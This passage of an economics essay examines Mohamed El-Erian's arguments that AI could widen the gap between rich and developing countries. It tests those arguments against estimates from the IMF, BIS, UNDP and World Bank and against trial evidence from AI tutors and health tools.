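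In September 2026 El-Erian called for partnerships between governments and technology companies to speed up AI adoption and limit the damage. As an example he gave a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, for a private body with regulatory powers delegated by the government. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

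A month later, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *AI Is a Choice*, Imas, El-Erian and Manyika (2026) argued that AI will fulfill its potential only if workers, communities, AI labs, infrastructure developers and big companies all share in the gains. They used game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to argue that more cooperation can make AI work for everyone. El-Erian had already called AI "a cooperative game" in the One Decision interview, when discussing the need for countries to work together against dangerous uses.

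Sharing a project's gains can win over people who would otherwise block it. Suppose a data center would earn its owner $100 million but raise a town's electricity bills by $10 million. If the town gets nothing and can block the project, it will, and nobody earns anything. If the owner pays the town $20 million, the owner keeps $80 million and the town comes out $10 million ahead. The bargain works only if the town can trust the owner to keep paying after construction.

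Both of El-Erian's co-authors work for Google, which sells AI and would benefit if the public accepted it more readily. Alex Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the mental work people do. He and James Manyika also helped write the Google study that El-Erian praised in September. Bick and colleagues' survey is useful partly because it supports the finding of shallow adoption without relying on Google's data.

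## Developing countries: will AI make them fall further behind?

El-Erian gave his fullest account of AI and poorer countries in his July 2025 keynote at the World Bank. He first explained why the world economy no longer helps developing countries as it once did, then turned to AI.

### A world order with America at its core

El-Erian argued that for much of the period since the Second World War, the world economy had a core and a periphery, and the shared aim was for the two to converge. The United States, at the core, guaranteed other countries' security, kept sea lanes open, supplied their reserve currency and helped contain financial crises. In return, it had great influence over institutions such as the World Bank and profited from the world's demand for dollars and American securities.

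He named three forces that undermined this order. First, governments paid too little attention to who was losing out, and politically influential groups became alienated. Second, China grew too large for the system to absorb. Its people were still fairly poor, so its government kept pursuing export-led growth while other countries expected it to open its markets and take on wider responsibilities. Third, the United States became a source of shocks, including the 2008 financial crisis, repeated tariffs, sanctions on payments and the dismantling of its foreign aid.

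El-Erian saw no country ready to replace the United States at the core. But he noted that developing countries as a group had coped fairly well with the latest shocks, unlike in the debt crisis he witnessed as an intern. He credited their own reforms for this.

### Four priorities

El-Erian's first priority for developing countries is self-insurance. Governments should keep their economies stable, deepen their financial markets and strengthen regulation, so that a shock from abroad does not set off a crisis at home. In July 2025 he thought it was a good time for such reforms, because large deficits and falling interest rates in America and Europe would support demand for other countries' exports. He also warned that investors might struggle to absorb all the government bonds issued to fund those deficits, which would make borrowing more expensive for developing countries and could make it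 harder for them to raise money abroad.

The second priority is closer ties with other countries, including more trade among developing countries. But emerging economies face twice as many barriers when they trade with each other as when they sell to rich countries, according to Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, in *Looking back, looking forward* (2026), an interview with the London think tank OMFIF.

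The third priority is to prepare for new technologies, above all AI. The fourth applies only to the few developing countries with large foreign savings. El-Erian advised them to reduce their heavy reliance on dollar assets. He thought many American assets were overpriced and that US government bonds had become worse at protecting investors from losses elsewhere.

Suppose a fund holds $60 billion in shares and $40 billion in bonds, and shares fall by 20 percent. The fund loses $8 billion if bonds rise by 10 percent, and $16 billion if they fall by 10 percent.

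This advice fits his confidence in American growth, because shares in a fast-growing economy can still be a poor investment if they are overpriced. He wanted the change to be slow, since no other currency or market can replace the dollar. In the One Decision interview that November, he said some countries were already swapping dollar reserves for gold "at the margin". But he called the United States "the cleanest dirty shirt", meaning that its rivals' currencies had worse flaws.

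### "New electricity" and its wiring

In the keynote, El-Erian borrowed a description of AI as a "new electricity" and said that nobody can benefit from electricity without wiring. The wiring for AI includes digital infrastructure, skilled workers and regulation that encourages innovation. On One Decision, he added energy to the list.

El-Erian gave as much weight to the opportunity as to the danger. He imagined AI tools diagnosing patients in remote clinics, adapting lessons to pupils in poorly equipped schools and helping farmers grow more food. On the podcast he described an African village whose clinic suddenly has access to world-class health advice. He put health and education first because a country needs healthy, educated workers before it can prosper.

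AI should bring large gains where expertise is scarce, which could help poor countries catch up. A tool that reads scans saves some time for specialists at a city hospital that has ten of them, but at a rural clinic with only a nurse, it may provide a diagnosis that patients could not otherwise get.

El-Erian wanted the World Bank and the regional development banks to help countries use this opportunity. He asked them to collect and share what works, and to train their staff to answer practical questions, such as how AI agents can fill gaps in a workforce without displacing people. He also called for more cross-border projects, larger emergency funds and a different approach to fragile countries, where governments often cannot provide basic services.

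El-Erian warned that developing countries will "cement a destructive process of reverse convergence" if they fail to lay the foundations for spreading new technologies. In the newspaper version of the speech, he wrote more cautiously that they "risk falling further behind". He gave no figures in either version.

### When would convergence reverse?

AI can slow convergence without reversing it. Let *p* be the yearly growth of income per person in poor countries without AI, and *r* the same for rich countries. Let *a* be the growth that AI adds in poor countries and *b* the growth it adds in rich ones, all in percentage points. Income in poor countries, relative to rich ones, then changes each year by about

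(*p* + *a*) − (*r* + *b*).

AI slows convergence if *b* is larger than *a*. It reverses convergence only if

*b* − *a* > *p* − *r*,

where *p* − *r* is the poor countries' existing growth advantage. If poor countries grow by 4 percent and rich ones by 2, the advantage is 2 points. Should AI add 0.5 points in poor countries and 1.5 in rich ones, poor countries would still catch up, at half the previous speed. They would start falling behind only if AI added more than 2.5 points in rich countries.

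In OMFIF's interview, Gill expected developing economies to grow by 3.6 percent in 2026 and advanced ones by 1.5 to 1.6 percent, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Excluding China and India, developing economies would grow by only 2.6 percent, which halves the difference.

These figures are for total output, including whatever AI has added so far. Population grows about a percentage point faster in developing countries outside China and India than in rich countries. By a rough calculation, income per person therefore grows at about the same rate in both groups.

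Even a small effect from AI could therefore cause reverse convergence in many of these countries, and some are already falling behind without it. Gill said that convergence had stalled, and had reversed in parts of the world. Income per person in the median middle-income economy was about 6 percent of the American level in the 1970s or 1980s, and about the same in 2024.

### Estimates from the IMF and the BIS

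In *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), seven IMF economists tried to measure AI's effect on the gap between richer and poorer countries. They compared countries' exposure to AI, their preparedness to use it, and their access to chips, computing power and data. Exposure, the share of jobs that AI could change substantially, is about 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.

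Cerutti and colleagues used a model of the world economy in which households, firms and governments react to one another. They treated AI as a rise in productivity that was larger in regions that scored higher on exposure, preparedness and access. In their more optimistic scenario, AI raises output after ten years by 5.4 percent in the United States, 3.0 to 3.5 percent in emerging markets and 2.7 percent in low-income countries.

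The gap between the United States and low-income countries is about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. That would slow convergence for developing countries as a group but not reverse it, because their growth advantage is about 2 points. The model is built on the assumption that better-prepared regions gain more, so it can't be used to prove that preparation matters. It can be used to estimate how large the gap could become if that assumption is right.

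Preparation alone would not close the gap either. The economists also ran a scenario in which poorer countries match the best-prepared countries in their own income group, and the inequality persisted. Today's AI can improve fewer tasks in a country where most people work in farming and construction, even if its digital infrastructure is perfect. El-Erian said little about this limit.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a different kind of test in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses data on 16 industries in 56 economies to test whether industries where AI is most useful, such as finance and education, grew faster relative to farming or construction in countries better prepared for AI.

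They measured preparedness with an IMF index that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to four categories: digital infrastructure, skills and labor policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. These closely match El-Erian's wiring. The median score was 0.71 in advanced economies and 0.54 in emerging and developing ones. But scores in the second group ranged from 0.35 in Nepal to 0.80 in Singapore, which the BIS counts as an emerging economy.

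The exposed industries did grow faster in better-prepared countries between 2022 and 2023. The economists used this pattern to calculate how the same improvement in preparedness would affect each country's growth. A follow-up bulletin, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), put the average effect at 0.6 percentage points in advanced economies and 0.45 in emerging ones. The original paper rounded the second figure to "around 0.4".

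Both figures are measured relative to Cambodia, the country with the smallest effect, so they do not show how much growth AI has added in total. The 0.15-point gap comes only from rich countries' larger share of industries such as finance, and does not account for their being better prepared to begin with.

If this gap of about 0.15 percent a year lasted for ten years, incomes in advanced economies would rise by about 1.5 percent relative to those in emerging ones. A country at 10 percent of the American income level would fall to about 9.85 percent if nothing else changed.

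This is not a forecast, and the economists wrote that long-run projections need a different model. Their data cover one year, when few firms used generative AI heavily. Good infrastructure and skilled workers help banks and software firms with or without AI, so some of the pattern may have other causes.

In the bulletin's ten-year simulation, AI raises output in advanced economies by more than 2 percentage points relative to emerging ones. If countries halve their preparedness gap with the United States, the difference falls below 1 point. This supports El-Erian's view that preparation matters a great deal. Gambacorta and colleagues write in their summary of the earlier paper that many emerging economies would still grow faster than advanced ones but catch up more slowly.

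### Old divergences and lost export jobs

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares AI with the steam engine. Its article *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), which summarizes a longer 2025 report, notes that incomes barely differed between regions in 1800, but that by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer than the rest. UNDP's economists fear that AI could cause a similar split unless governments intervene.

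Their evidence comes from Asia and the Pacific, where about a quarter of people are still offline. Only about one in four city residents, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet. These figures show how far some countries are from being able to use AI well, but not how much growth they would lose as a result.

UNDP also cites One Laptop per Child, a program that gave computers to children in poor countries. Many of the laptops went unused or were misused because schools lacked trained teachers, suitable lessons and reliable connections. The program is the best historical example of El-Erian's point about wiring.

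AI could also weaken the industries that have helped poor countries catch up. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, automation threatens export manufacturing, such as Bangladesh's garment industry, and the call centers and back offices of India and the Philippines. If these losses outweighed AI's benefits within poor countries, *a* would be negative, and the gap with rich countries could widen even if rich countries gained little.

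The evidence so far is mixed. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites an online freelance platform where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. It also cites studies that found no effect on outsourcing or suggested that it could grow. Developing countries, led by China, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. Malaysia and Vietnam may therefore gain from the AI boom as suppliers, but most low-income countries have little to supply.

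### The World Bank's more hopeful view

The World Bank is more optimistic than El-Erian. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The shares of jobs in which AI could make workers more productive are much closer, at 16.2 and 18.7 percent, according to the bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

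But fewer jobs at risk can also mean smaller gains. A farmer who works by hand is safe from being replaced by a chatbot partly because it can do little of the work. The World Bank treats this low exposure mainly as protection, while in the IMF model it is a reason poor countries benefit less.

In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises growth more in rich countries than in developing ones. Potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, rises from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing countries would keep catching up, but at less than half the speed, because their growth advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

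The result could be worse outside China and India. If the other developing countries gained only the average 0.8 points, a gap of 1.6 points would exceed their advantage of about 1 point in total growth, and convergence would reverse. This comparison is rough because it compares one year's expected growth with a long-run scenario. Still, it suggests that the risk of reverse convergence rises as AI becomes more useful, because countries that miss out on it forgo larger gains.

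The World Bank and El-Erian agree that who benefits from AI depends largely on preparation. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains to the wider use of AI in advanced economies. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68 percent lack a consistent internet connection. Of 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda has published a national AI strategy.

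El-Erian and the World Bank differ over how much a country must build before it can start using AI. El-Erian's comparison with electricity suggests that the infrastructure has to come first. The World Bank puts more emphasis on "small AI", cheap tools that work with whatever a village already has. Some run offline on a phone, and others answer questions by text message or voice call. One such tool, Nuru, identifies crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf and has proved more accurate than government farm advisers.

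Governments or local firms usually have to adapt these tools. For example, a medical system trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. The World Bank therefore expects the largest benefits from adapting existing AI to local languages and conditions, which costs far less than building new models. Wiring still matters for the larger gains, but El-Erian's metaphor is too strict because a poor country can get some benefits before the wiring is complete.

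### Evidence from schools and clinics

The best evidence for his hopes about schools comes from Ghana, where an AI tutor called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones with weak connections. In a randomized trial, pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained the equivalent of nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each.

The trial assigned the tutor to pupils at random, so it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of schools that chose to buy it with schools that did not. But Rori relies on scripted lessons, and its users got an hour of practice a week, so some of the gain may come from good lessons and extra practice rather than from AI. Higher test scores would also take years to affect national income, because the pupils must first find work that uses their skills.

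Evidence on health is thinner. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could put questions to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often. In Bangladesh, AI helped clinics screen nearly 40 percent more patients a day for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Neither result shows that patients' health improved. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

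Cheap access does not guarantee equal benefits either. When small business owners in Kenya received advice from an AI assistant on WhatsApp, only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice. Countries with the same tools could benefit unequally for the same reason.

El-Erian's request that the World Bank collect and share information on what works seems to address the right problem. Developing countries already have thousands of AI pilot projects, and the World Bank considers it harder to find out which ones succeed than to start more. More than half of the government agencies it surveyed had no system for evaluating how well their AI performs.
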